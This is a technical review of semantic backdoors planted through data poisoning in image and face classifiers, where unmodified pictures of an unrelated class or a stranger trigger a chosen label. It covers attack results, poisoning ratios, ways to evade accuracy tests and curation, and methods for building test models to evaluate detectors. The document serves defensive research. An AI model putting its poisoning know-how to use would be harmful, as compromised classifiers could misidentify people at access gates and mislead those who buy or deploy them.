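# Semantic backdoors triggered by an out-of-distribution class in face-recognition and image classifiers

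## What a semantic backdoor is and how it differs from a patch trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs they choose. The model works normally on all other inputs. The feature of an input that activates the backdoor is called the trigger. In image models, the standard trigger is a small fixed pattern, such as a few bright pixels or a sticker, that the attacker adds to an otherwise ordinary picture. The trigger of a semantic backdoor is instead something that an unmodified picture shows. In the extreme case, it is a whole class of things that the model was never meant to handle. For example, a classifier for animals and vehicles might label pictures of fruit "horse", or a face classifier might identify a particular stranger as an enrolled person.

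### Classifiers, labels and poisoned training data

An image classifier is a function with a fixed list of possible answers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the list has ten entries, among them horse, bird, frog and truck. The classifier takes the pixel values of an image *x* and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

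$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Because the probabilities over the listed classes add up to one, a closed-set classifier like this cannot output "none of these", so it gives even a photograph of a pear one of the ten labels. The pear is out-of-distribution (OOD) for this model, meaning it comes from a different source or class than the data the model was meant to handle.

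An image classifier learns how to turn pixels into scores from examples, rather than from rules someone wrote. The developer collects a training set of images with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (often millions of numbers) until the outputs on those images come close to the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on images held out of training. The algorithm does not check whether labels are correct, and data poisoning exploits this. An attacker adds examples to the training set or changes the labels of existing ones, and the algorithm fits the model to those along with the rest.

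The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give to trigger images. A model trained with the mislabelled trigger images is a poisoned model, and one trained without them is a clean model. The usual measure of the attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of held-out trigger images that receive the target label. The attacker also needs the model to be as accurate on ordinary images as a buyer expects, because the buyer will probably test it before accepting it.

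### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the example that most later work builds on. The researchers took a detector that distinguishes US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign, onto copies of training images and labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit". The poisoned model then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean model. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful buyer might notice but would be unlikely to attribute to an attack. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

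In principle, an attacker could do this with two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that only detects a yellow square, plus a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the architecture, so training has to fit both jobs into one set of weights. It seems to do roughly that, since in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign model, Gu and his co-authors found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

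### The same trick with nothing added

A year later Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used no sticker. They wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier to label certain cars "bird", and they took their trigger images from the dataset: 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They changed the labels and added only some random noise to the pictures to help the model generalise. Right after the attack the model labelled almost 100% of the held-out trigger images "bird". The test was limited, though, because for each trigger it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

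Unlike a pattern backdoor, a semantic backdoor causes errors on images the attacker never handles. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With stickers or other physical tampering, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor makes every car with the poisoned model misread them with no further effort. They also argue that a pattern backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, a computed change to an image that fools even a clean model, because an attacker who can alter the image at use does not need to poison the model. That seems too strong for physical attacks, where a Post-it note is much easier to apply than a computed perturbation.

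The attacker gives up some control over when a semantic backdoor fires, because a trigger like a green car can appear whether or not he wants it to. He can avoid this by choosing a feature that only he can supply, such as an unusual hat.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) trigger differs even more from a sticker. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2025), Berta, Danner and colleagues added pictures of fruit and vegetables, labeled "horse", to the training set of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Fruit and vegetables are the trigger class, meaning the OOD class whose images set off the backdoor.

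| | Patch trigger (yellow square) | Rare feature (green cars) | OOD trigger class (fruit as "horse") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the training data | A pattern on copies of ordinary images, and a wrong label | A wrong label on images already in the set | Images from elsewhere, under the target label |
| Change to the image at use | The pattern, digitally or as a real sticker | None | None |
| What a person sees in the incoming image | A familiar object with an odd mark on it | A familiar object | An everyday object that has no place in the system |
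| Small pattern common to all trigger images | Yes | Not reliably: the paint differs in shade, shape and position | No: a pear and a mushroom have no patch of pixels in common |

The last row matters most for detecting backdoors. Several well-known detectors search for the smallest change that pushes images into a given class and raise an alarm when that change is suspiciously small. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high-level natural feature has no such limit on its size. Inspecting the incoming images by eye doesn't help much either, because the pear photograph is ordinary and looks out of place only as an input to a horse classifier.

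### From odd cars to complete strangers

Semantic triggers vary considerably in how far they are from the data the model was built for. The closest are rare features within a class, such as the green cars. In another example, Sun and her co-authors trained a classifier for handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds to label an 8 on blue as a 3. It reached an ASR of 98.3% with 98.2% accuracy on clean images.

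Edge cases lie further from the normal data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, define them as examples whose probability under the normal data is at most *p*, a small number above zero. They labelled Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, as "truck" for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as "1" for a digit classifier. A model that generalises well may still classify the planes correctly despite the poison, because only their colours are unusual. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, count this as a weakness of edge cases.

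A common facial attribute such as a smile can serve as a semantic trigger if it is made rare in the ordinary training data. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) does this by using only expressionless faces in the ordinary training pictures and labelling the smiling pictures of all subjects as one person. At an automated passport gate, the attacker then only has to smile to be identified as that person, and there is no accessory for an officer to remove. *FaceHack* also uses make-up, ageing and smile filters from a phone app, but these alter the image, so only the natural expressions create a semantic backdoor in the strict sense.

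A composite backdoor is triggered when two objects, each harmless alone, appear in the same picture. Berta and colleagues count composite attacks as semantic, but Sun and her co-authors treat them as a separate category because the attacker has to manipulate the training images to create them.

The last type of trigger is an OOD class, whose images need not contain anything from the model's list of classes. Besides the fruit-and-horse example, Xu and colleagues used handwritten digits as the trigger for a CIFAR-10 classifier in their experiments, and they suggest trees or house numbers for a model that reads traffic signs. Berta and colleagues say that landmarks and styles of clothing would also work. A stranger's face is an OOD trigger for a classifier of enrolled people, although it looks far more like the normal data than fruit looks like horses.

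Wang and colleagues exclude *p* = 0 from their definition because, they say, inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect than inputs from its tail. This is a fair objection to the OOD-class backdoor, but only where somebody screens the incoming images. Easier detection does not help a buyer who has only the model and a set of ordinary test pictures.

### The formal definition and the disputed word

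Berta and colleagues write the attack as a change of training set. The clean set *D* gives way to a poisoned one:

$$D_p = D \cup B, \qquad B \subset \mathbb{R}^d \times \{t\}$$

Here ℝ<sup>*d*</sup> is the space of images, each a list of *d* numbers, and *t* is the target class. Every sample in *B* has the label *t*, and its image comes from a distribution that the attacker chooses. Training then proceeds as usual on *D*<sub>*p*</sub>. The formula does not require the images in *B* to resemble class *t* or one another.

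The attacker wants a trigger distribution with little or no overlap with *D*, because mislabelled images that look like the normal ones would lower the model's accuracy and reveal the attack. A clean model should also be no more likely to assign the trigger images to class *t* than it is to assign a random natural image to that class. If a clean model already labels most fruit "horse", for example, the attacker gains nothing by poisoning.

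With a patch trigger, the attacker makes poisoned samples by altering images from *D*. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes such a sample as (*T*(*x*; τ), *y*′), where *T* applies the trigger τ to an ordinary image *x*, and *y*′ is the label given to the altered image. Its formula for ASR applies *T* to the test images and counts how many are classified as the target class. An OOD class trigger has no *T*, so measuring ASR requires new pictures of the trigger class, and an evaluator who does not know that class cannot measure it.

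Authors disagree on what "semantic" covers. Sun and colleagues require the trigger to be a natural feature and the input to be left unmodified by the attacker. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) makes much the same distinction between artificial triggers, such as a white square, and semantic ones, such as green cars. But Sun and colleagues study attacks that move images from one listed class (the victim class) to another, such as from "car" to "frog". A pear belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes and so has no victim class, which means their working assumptions are narrower than their definition.

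The federated-learning literature uses the term differently. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) classes semantic attacks as in-distribution, with flipped labels on otherwise benign samples. Xu, Zhang and Hu also class semantic triggers as in-distribution, describe them as features or objects added to samples, and treat their own OOD attack as a new category. Berta and colleagues, by contrast, use "semantic backdoor" to mean specifically the OOD attack. Others apply the word to altered images. Abbasi and colleagues include eyeglasses and even stickers with a plausible meaning, and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes triggers such as black sunglasses that an image-editing model adds to a person.

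This matters when choosing a detector, because a tool that finds "semantic backdoors" may have been shown to work on green cars, painted sunglasses or fruit, and success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. It helps to check which images trigger the backdoor in the tool's test models. This report uses "semantic backdoor" to mean a backdoor that an unmodified image triggers by what it shows. The OOD-class backdoor is the variety whose trigger images are furthest from the classifier's normal inputs.

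### Who could plant one

The most obvious attacker is a company that trains models for others. In the arrangement Gu et al. describe, a customer sends a network design and training data, gets back the trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The test set for a horse-and-truck classifier contains no fruit, so it can't show how the model classifies fruit. The same is largely true of a ready-made model that the customer downloads and adapts. The trainer controls the whole process and never has to show anyone the set *B*.

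An attacker who only contributes data has less power. Sun and her co-authors assume such an attacker, who can change some labels in the training set but has no direct access to the model. That is enough to plant a backdoor triggered by green cars. Berta and colleagues think this method would be hard to use with an OOD class, because the trigger images are unrelated to the task and would stand out in a published dataset, as pears would among horses. They therefore assume that the model's creator plants the backdoor to gain control over the applications that others build on the model.

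The reasoning holds for fruit if someone inspects the images. Abbasi and colleagues warn that many poisoned examples may get past the filters in large, noisy or weakly curated datasets. The reasoning is probably also weaker for faces. A reviewer scrolling through a folder of horses will notice a pear, but has to compare the faces to notice a stranger's portraits among those of an enrolled person. A data contributor could therefore plant a backdoor in a carelessly curated face dataset when the same attempt would fail in an animal dataset.

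The remaining possible attacker is a participant in federated learning, in which many phones or institutions train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which averages them. The server never receives the images, so its operator cannot spot the pears among them. In the attack by Xu, Zhang and Hu, each malicious participant replaces a share of its local images with OOD ones under the target label, and they found that replacing 30% was often enough for its local model to learn the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed for their green and striped cars that one participant, selected for a single round, could insert a backdoor into the shared model by scaling up its update. An unusually large update is conspicuous if the server can inspect individual contributions, and the later attacks try to disguise it.

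## How an unrelated class becomes the trigger

A closed-set classifier has to give a picture of fruit one of its existing labels, even if it has no fruit class. Ordinary training doesn't specify which one, so an attacker only has to make the model choose "horse", and can usually do this without changing how it classifies actual horses and trucks.

### What clean training leaves open

If the training images contain no fruit, errors on fruit never affect the weights, so the label a classifier gives fruit is a by-product of fitting the weights to other things. If the classifier assigned about the same probability to every class when shown fruit, the user could reject the prediction.

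Mathematically there is little reason to expect this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied the common kind of network whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, *Vx* + *a*. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, α*x* stays inside a single region, so the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. The softmax depends only on these gaps, and the probability of the leading class *k* goes to one:

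$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

This holds for almost every *x*, provided that no region's matrix *V* has two identical rows, a condition that a normally trained network almost certainly meets. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions can't catch these inputs.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture of a pear cannot be arbitrarily far from a picture of a horse, and Hein and his co-authors note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In their experiments, they added noise images to the training batches and penalised any confident prediction on them. The models classified normal images about as well as before, but became less confident on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets not used in training. A developer can therefore train a model to be unsure about unrelated images with little loss of accuracy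 on its normal task, and the attacker uses the same freedom to make the model classify them as "horse".

### An illustration with two features

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is that of a real classifier's last layer. Suppose the earlier layers reduce every image to two features, (*u*, *v*). Feature *u* separates class A from class B: it is 2 for a typical A and −2 for a typical B. Feature *v* measures something that normal images lack, such as the texture of fruit skin, so it is 0 for both classes. The logit of each class is *u* times one weight plus *v* times another. For a single image, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the weights of class *i* is

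$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,(u, v)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of the class and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the other. Since *v* is 0 in every normal image, the *v* part of the gradient is always 0, and clean training never changes the weights on *v*. If they start at 0, the clean model might end up with weights (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B.

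The attacker now adds images with features (0, 3) and the label A. The clean model gives them a probability of 0.50 for A, so the gradient is (0, −1.5) for A's weights and (0, 1.5) for B's. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises A's weight on *v*, lowers B's by the same amount, and does not change either weight on *u*. Suppose training stops at (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B. A trigger image then has logits of 3 and −3, and its probability for A is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶), or 0.998.

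| Image | Features (*u*, *v*) | Probability of A, clean model | Probability of A, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Normal B | (−2, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Trigger image | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| A different OOD image | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Unusual B with a lot of *v* | (−2, 3) | 0.018 | 0.88 |

The two normal images get the same probabilities as before, so an accuracy test on images like these would not reveal the change. The unusual B is now labelled A. An attacker avoids this kind of error by choosing a trigger class that overlaps little with the normal data. The image at (0, 1) also changes label, even though the model was not trained on it.

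In real networks, the earlier layers also learn, so poisoned training can create a fruit feature that the clean network lacked, and features are rarely as separate as *u* and *v*. This is probably why the accuracies measured below change by fractions of a percentage point instead of staying exactly the same.

### From one photograph to a whole class

The simplest trigger of this kind is a single picture, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) call an input-instance key in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They tested it on a face classifier for 1,283 people, picking one face photograph at random as the key and another person's name as the target label. They made five copies of the photograph, changed every pixel value by a random amount of up to 5 on a 0-to-255 scale, and added the copies to a training set of about 600,000 images under that name. The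 copies look the same as the original to a human eye.

After training, the model gave the target label to the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies, with a confidence of almost 1.0, in each of ten repetitions with different keys and targets. Accuracy on normal faces was between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for the clean model. Other photographs used as wrong keys never produced the target label. Only five of the 600,000 training images were copies of the photograph, but they made up about 1% of the images under the target's name, because the average person in this dataset has fewer than 500 pictures.

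In a further test, similar to the toy example, Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a face network that others had trained on clean data, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. Five copies were again enough for 100% success. The earlier layers were not trained on the key photograph with its false label, so their existing features must have been distinctive enough for the last layer to attach a new name to them.

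The attack was tested only on noisy copies of the key photograph. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the system to recognise his face as someone else's, and they use noise to represent the differences between cameras. But a new photograph of the same man, with another expression or in other light, differs from the key by much more than 5 units per pixel. They also had 100% success using photographs of five friends as keys, but each key was still one particular photograph, so the experiments don't show whether a second picture of the same friend would have worked.

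The explanation of the attack suggests how to extend it. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and it will usually classify new inputs correctly if they come from the same distribution. Here the distribution was "this photograph plus a little noise". The argument doesn't require such a narrow distribution, so an attacker could replace it with "photographs of this man" or "photographs of cats".

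In *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack*, Harikumar, Do and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers for German traffic signs and added 50 pictures of cats, or 50 of trucks, from CIFAR-10 under the label of one sign. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor, and "host-free" means that the trigger is the entire picture rather than part of an ordinary image. They also did the reverse, training CIFAR-10 classifiers with 25 pictures of "stop" or "main road" signs under one of the CIFAR-10 labels. In each direction, they paired two trigger classes with five target classes to make ten poisoned models.

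| | Traffic-sign classifier, cats or trucks as trigger | CIFAR-10 classifier, road signs as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger images in training | 50 | 25 |
| Success on those same images | 100% | 100% |
| Success on unseen images of the trigger class | 81.5% | 90.8% |
| Normal accuracy, poisoned models | 98.10% | 87.06% |
| Normal accuracy, clean models | 98.12% | 87.22% |

The 100% only means that the networks had memorised their training pictures. The actual attack success rate is the figure for unseen images, and it is high enough to be useful to an attacker, who would get through about four times out of five with a random picture of a cat. Success may vary considerably between models, since the standard deviation across the ten traffic-sign models appears to be about eight percentage points. Harikumar and her co-authors also ran three existing defences on the models, and none reliably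 exposed the backdoor.

These success rates are reported without a baseline for how often the clean models already gave the cats and signs the target label. Chance is unlikely to explain much of an 80% or 90% rate across ten different pairings of trigger and target, but the missing baseline matters more for the other experiment.

In that experiment the trigger class looks much like the normal data. Harikumar and colleagues removed the "keep right" sign from the list of 43 signs and trained a classifier on the remaining 42, plus 25 "keep right" pictures labeled "keep left". For CIFAR-10 they removed automobiles and added 25 of them labeled "truck". The classifiers gave unseen trigger images the target label 90.7% of the time for the signs and 82.6% for the automobiles, with normal accuracies of 98.05% and 87.61%. The similarity helps the attacker because such images might go unnoticed in a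 casual look through the training data, as a hexagonal stop sign might among octagonal ones.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, partly because only one model was trained per dataset. A clean classifier that has never seen an automobile would probably also label many of them as trucks. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of the 82.6% is due to the poison. The same caution applies to faces, since a clean model may identify a stranger as an enrolled person they resemble.

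### How many trigger images, and how varied

Harikumar and colleagues varied the number of trigger images. As the number grew, the attack's success on unseen trigger images improved most, but too many began to lower normal accuracy, which could reveal the attack. They chose 50 and 25 as a compromise.

An attacker needs more images when the trigger class is more varied. Stop signs are nearly identical apart from lighting, angle and background, while cats come in many colours and poses. If the training pictures show only cats sitting upright, a curled-up cat may have few of the features that the network has learned to connect with the target label. In the two-feature example, such an image would have its unusual content in a third feature, *w*, that was 0 in all the poisoned training images. Training would not have changed the weights on *w*, so the attack would fail on that image. Harikumar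 and her co-authors therefore advise choosing trigger images that cover all the main varieties of the class.

The results so far fit this account:

| Trigger | Training images | Success on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| One face photograph with slight noise (Chen and colleagues) | 5 | 100% |
| One type of road sign (Harikumar and colleagues) | 25 | 90.8% |
| Automobiles, labelled "truck" (Harikumar and colleagues) | 25 | 82.6% |
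| Cats or trucks (Harikumar and colleagues) | 50 | 81.5% |

However, the rows also differ in classifier and training settings, and an automobile may resemble a legitimate class other than the target, which a stop sign hardly does. Berta and colleagues used far broader triggers for CIFAR-10, such as all the fruit and vegetables in a related dataset, and reached an average success rate of about 90% by adding every available image of the group. So a varied class doesn't stop an attacker who has plenty of images, as a company that trains the model itself would.

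The raw counts also understate how much weight the trigger images get in training. Harikumar and colleagues put three of their 25 road signs into each batch of 128 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the network would process each road sign nearly 50 times for every time it processed an ordinary picture. Someone who controls the training can easily arrange this, but an outsider who only contributes data would have to submit many copies or many more distinct pictures. The finding that 25 images are enough therefore doesn't apply to the outsider.

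### What else ends up in the poisoned class

When the trigger class is OOD, inputs the attacker did not choose often trigger the backdoor too. Berta and colleagues ran their poisoned models on OOD images from outside the trigger class and counted how many received each label. Many of the models also assigned these images to the poisoned class, which acted "almost like an OOD-detector class". A model poisoned to label fruit "horse" might therefore give furniture or household appliances the same label.

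The image at (0, 1) in the two-feature example has the same problem. Fruit differs from the normal classes partly in ways specific to fruit and partly in ways it shares with other foreign objects. The training data contains no chairs, for example, so the network never sees a chair with a label other than "horse", which would force it to tell these differences apart. This explanation is plausible, but Berta and colleagues report the pattern without testing its cause.

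A developer could openly add a class to collect inputs that are far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds such a class and proves that it outweighs the original classes sufficiently far from the training data. In a poisoned model, a legitimate label seems to play part of this role.

This is a problem for the attacker because someone may notice it. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger class can still look for the backdoor by running a large, mixed collection of unrelated pictures through the model and checking whether one label receives a suspiciously large share.

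Clean models complicate that test because they also assign many OOD images to some classes and very few to others, as Berta and colleagues found. In the two-feature example, the clean model gave trigger images a neutral 0.50 only because the weights on *v* started at exactly 0, whereas real training starts from random values. With starting weights on *v* of 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, the clean model would assign the trigger image to A with a probability of 0.86, and training on clean images would not correct this.

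Berta and colleagues call it a natural backdoor when a clean model already gives images of a foreign class one particular label. To keep such cases out of their experiments, they excluded the class that most strongly activated the target label in a clean model, then chose a trigger class at random from the rest. As a result, clean models gave the trigger images the target label only about as often as chance would predict, so the high rates in the poisoned models must come from the poisoning.

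An evaluator who finds that a model labels nearly all mushrooms "frog" has not yet shown that there was an attack. The evaluator also needs to know how clean models with the same architecture and training data label mushrooms, and should preferably test several, since random starting weights can make clean models differ.

### The same construction as an ownership mark

Companies have a legitimate reason to train a model to give odd, prearranged labels to a secret set of pictures. If they suspect that a competitor has copied the model, they can query the competitor's model with those pictures and check whether it returns the same labels. An independent model would almost never match them all. These trained responses are called a watermark, which is technically a backdoor that its maker intends to use as evidence of copying.

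In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed three kinds of secret images: ordinary images with added content, images with noise, and images unrelated to the model's task. The unrelated images are similar to the OOD trigger classes above. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* reported that IBM, where the work was done, might use the method internally or in a customer product.

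Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave each of 100 abstract images a randomly chosen label. A CIFAR-10 model trained with these images returned all 100 assigned labels, while a model trained without them matched 7%. Accuracy on normal test images was 93.81% for the first model and 93.42% for the second. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, the model trained with the abstract images again returned every assigned label, while the model trained without them returned none. The two ImageNet models had almost the same accuracy on normal images.

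They attribute this to over-parameterisation. The network has many more weights than its task requires, so it can also store 100 arbitrary exceptions. Unlike cats or fruit, the abstract images share no label and have little in common, so the network has no class to generalise from. The owner doesn't need it to generalise, because he checks the mark with the same 100 pictures. The experiment is good evidence that a network can absorb unrelated images with little effect on its main task, but it doesn't show whether a trigger will work on new pictures.

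Adi and colleagues assume in their theory that a model labels meaningless inputs at random, with equal probability for each class. The 7% match does not confirm this, although it is close to the 10% expected by chance. They assigned the images' labels at random, so the expected match is 10% for any unmarked model, even one that calls every abstract image "frog". The result is also compatible with the uneven labelling that Berta and colleagues observed.

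When Adi and colleagues trained a model with the secret images from the start, further training on clean data hardly weakened the mark. Their CIFAR-10 model still returned 72% of the secret labels after they retrained it on a different dataset, STL-10, and restored the original output layer. Marks added to an already trained model were easier to remove. A malicious backdoor trained in from the start may well be just as persistent, so adapting a purchased model to the customer's own data may not remove it.

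Watermarks also complicate testing for backdoors. A supplier who marks a model by labelling unrelated pictures of one kind with a single class has built what a detector should recognise as a semantic backdoor, and a tester can't tell from the weights why he did it. He also has a reason not to disclose the pictures in advance, because a thief who knows them can retrain the model to give other answers. As a partial solution, Adi and colleagues propose that the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the secret images and labels before any dispute arises, which fixes them without revealing them. An evaluator could ask for such a commitment, but it would only prove that the supplier chose the images beforehand, and an attacker could make one just as easily.

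## Building and measuring test models, with VGGFace2 as the worked example

If a detector flags a purchased model as backdoored, the buyer usually can't check whether it is correct, because only the supplier knows how the model was trained. To measure how often a detector is right, an evaluator has to run it on models whose training history is known, which in practice means training some models with a backdoor and some without.

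The largest effort of this kind is TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), its test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Each round of the competition had separate sets of models for developing and testing detectors. Each model came with a few ordinary images from its training data, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025). The triggers included pixel patterns and Instagram filters, but Berta and colleagues found no semantic backdoors among them. A good TrojAI score is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find a semantic backdoor, such as fruit labelled "horse".

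TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models because of ordinary misclassification errors, a problem that applies to any kind of backdoor. If the poisoned test models are less accurate on their normal task than the clean ones, a detector that only recognises inaccurate models will score well. The clean and poisoned test models should therefore be as similar as possible in everything except the poison.

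### Fourteen clean models and fourteen poisoned ones

Berta and colleagues trained their models in pools of 28, half clean and half poisoned. The clean models in a pool have the same architecture, training images and settings, but differ in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. This variation is necessary because two clean training runs never produce quite the same network, and a detector has to tolerate the difference.

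For each poisoned model, they added images of a randomly chosen trigger class to a randomly chosen target class, so a detector that recognises only one trigger can't score well on the whole pool. They poisoned only one class per model because this probably changes the model least and makes detection hardest. For comparison, they trained CIFAR-10 models with a different trigger class for each of the ten labels. Accuracy was 0.93 and the average ASR was 0.86, so a network can hold ten of these backdoors at once with little loss.

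They built pools from four datasets, using ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers:

| Dataset | Normal classes | Trigger class | Accuracy on normal images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | A CIFAR-100 superclass | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Imagenette | 10 easily distinguished ImageNet classes | Another ImageNet class | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Imagewoof | Dog breeds | Apparently another ImageNet class | 0.78 | 0.94 |
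| VGGFace2 | 100 people | A person outside the 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses of five, one of which is "fruit and vegetables". A superclass has 2,500 training images and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, so in the model from the earlier example, a third of the "horse" training images showed fruit or vegetables.

The Imagewoof models have a low accuracy of 0.78 because they confuse similar dog breeds. An evaluator who saw only this number might wrongly blame the poison. The ASR is higher than the accuracy, presumably because most trigger images look less like the normal classes than the breeds look like one another. Accuracy and ASR also depend on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network reached an accuracy of 0.96 and an ASR of 0.92, while a small vision transformer reached 0.82 and 0.78.

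CIFAR-10 and Imagenette each have two further pools that use adversarial training. Those models were trained on images altered to make them fail, so that small changes to an image are less likely to change the label. The face models had only normal training.

### The VGGFace2 dataset

VGGFace2 contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, mostly actors, athletes and politicians. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017, *VGGFace2*) collected it at Oxford. They started with 500,000 names of public figures and kept 9,244 for whom an image search mostly returned one person. For each name they downloaded up to 1,400 pictures from Google Image Search, including 200 from adding "sideview" to the name and 200 from adding "very young". They then removed pictures without a detectable face, near-duplicates and pictures of the wrong person. Each remaining person has 80 to 843 photographs, and the average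 is 362.6.

Two steps in cleaning VGGFace2 matter for a backdoor experiment. Cao and colleagues looked for people who appeared twice under different names, such as will.i.am and William James Adams. The experiment would be meaningless if a supposed stranger were also in the label list under another name. They also aimed for more than 96% of the pictures under each name to show the right person, so a few labels may be wrong even without an attacker.

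VGGFace2 has 8,631 people in its training set and 500 in its test set, with no overlap. For a classifier trained on people from the training set, the test set can therefore supply people who are not among its classes.

The Oxford group released VGGFace2 publicly but has since withdrawn it. *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2023) links the withdrawal to legal, ethical and privacy concerns, and *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) says researchers typically gathered such collections from the internet without proper consent. Harvey's *VGG Face* (2021) makes the same complaint about the group's earlier dataset and adds that many of its pictures were copyrighted agency photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros et al., 2025) lists VGGFace2 as unavailable from its creators but notes that people often redistribute withdrawn datasets online. It also reports that the major computer-vision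 conferences CVPR and ICCV now caution against using retracted data.

An evaluator who finds a copy online therefore may still not be allowed to use it. European data-protection law and Illinois's biometric privacy law both protect facial data, and Berta and colleagues say that test data must comply with such rules even if nobody deploys the models.

A replacement for VGGFace2 is hard to find because the experiment needs many photographs of each person. The real-face datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues list as still available average 20, 29 and 68 images per person. Computer-generated faces are another option, but most public synthetic datasets have only 50 to 100 images per identity. They also don't entirely remove the privacy problem, since *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* shows that some generated images reproduce faces from the generator's training data.

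### One stranger added to 100 people

For the face pool, Berta and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the training identities with at least 400 photographs each. They set aside 10% of the photographs for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training, and another 10% for the final test. Each enrolled person therefore had at least 320 training photographs and 40 test photographs.

For the backdoor, they chose a random person from the 500 in the other part of the dataset and split that person's photographs the same way. The 400-photograph minimum seems to have applied only to the enrolled people. If the person chosen for the backdoor had the average number of photographs, about 290 would go to training and 36 to the test.

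These 290 photographs are less than 1% of the training set, but they could make up nearly half of the training images labeled with the target's name. Anyone who opened the target's folder would see photographs of two different people. The attacker in this experiment controls the training, so the result is not evidence that an outsider could add the same images unnoticed.

The average ASR was 0.96, so the poisoned models gave the target's name to nearly all the stranger's held-out photographs. These were different photographs of the same person, whereas Chen and colleagues had earlier tested their face backdoor on noisy copies of a single photograph. VGGFace2's makers searched for side views and younger faces and removed near-duplicates, though some test photographs may still come from the same event as a training photograph. All of them come from an image search, so the ASR could be lower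 at a door camera in poor light, but nobody has measured it there.

### In what sense a stranger is out of distribution

Photographs of a stranger differ from those of the 100 enrolled people only in who they show, because both sets show faces, come from the same search engine and went through the same cleaning, whereas a pear is unlike anything a classifier of horses and trucks has learned.

In the two-feature illustration, the attacker could use a feature that normal images lacked. A stranger's face probably has no such feature. Nose shape and the distance between the eyes also vary among the enrolled people, and clean training has already determined how they affect the scores. The stranger's face is a new combination of familiar features, and the poisoned model has to label that combination as the target while still identifying similar-looking people correctly. The high accuracy and ASR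 suggest that ResNet-18 can do this for 100 people. With thousands of enrolled people there would be more lookalikes, and the attack might be harder to hide.

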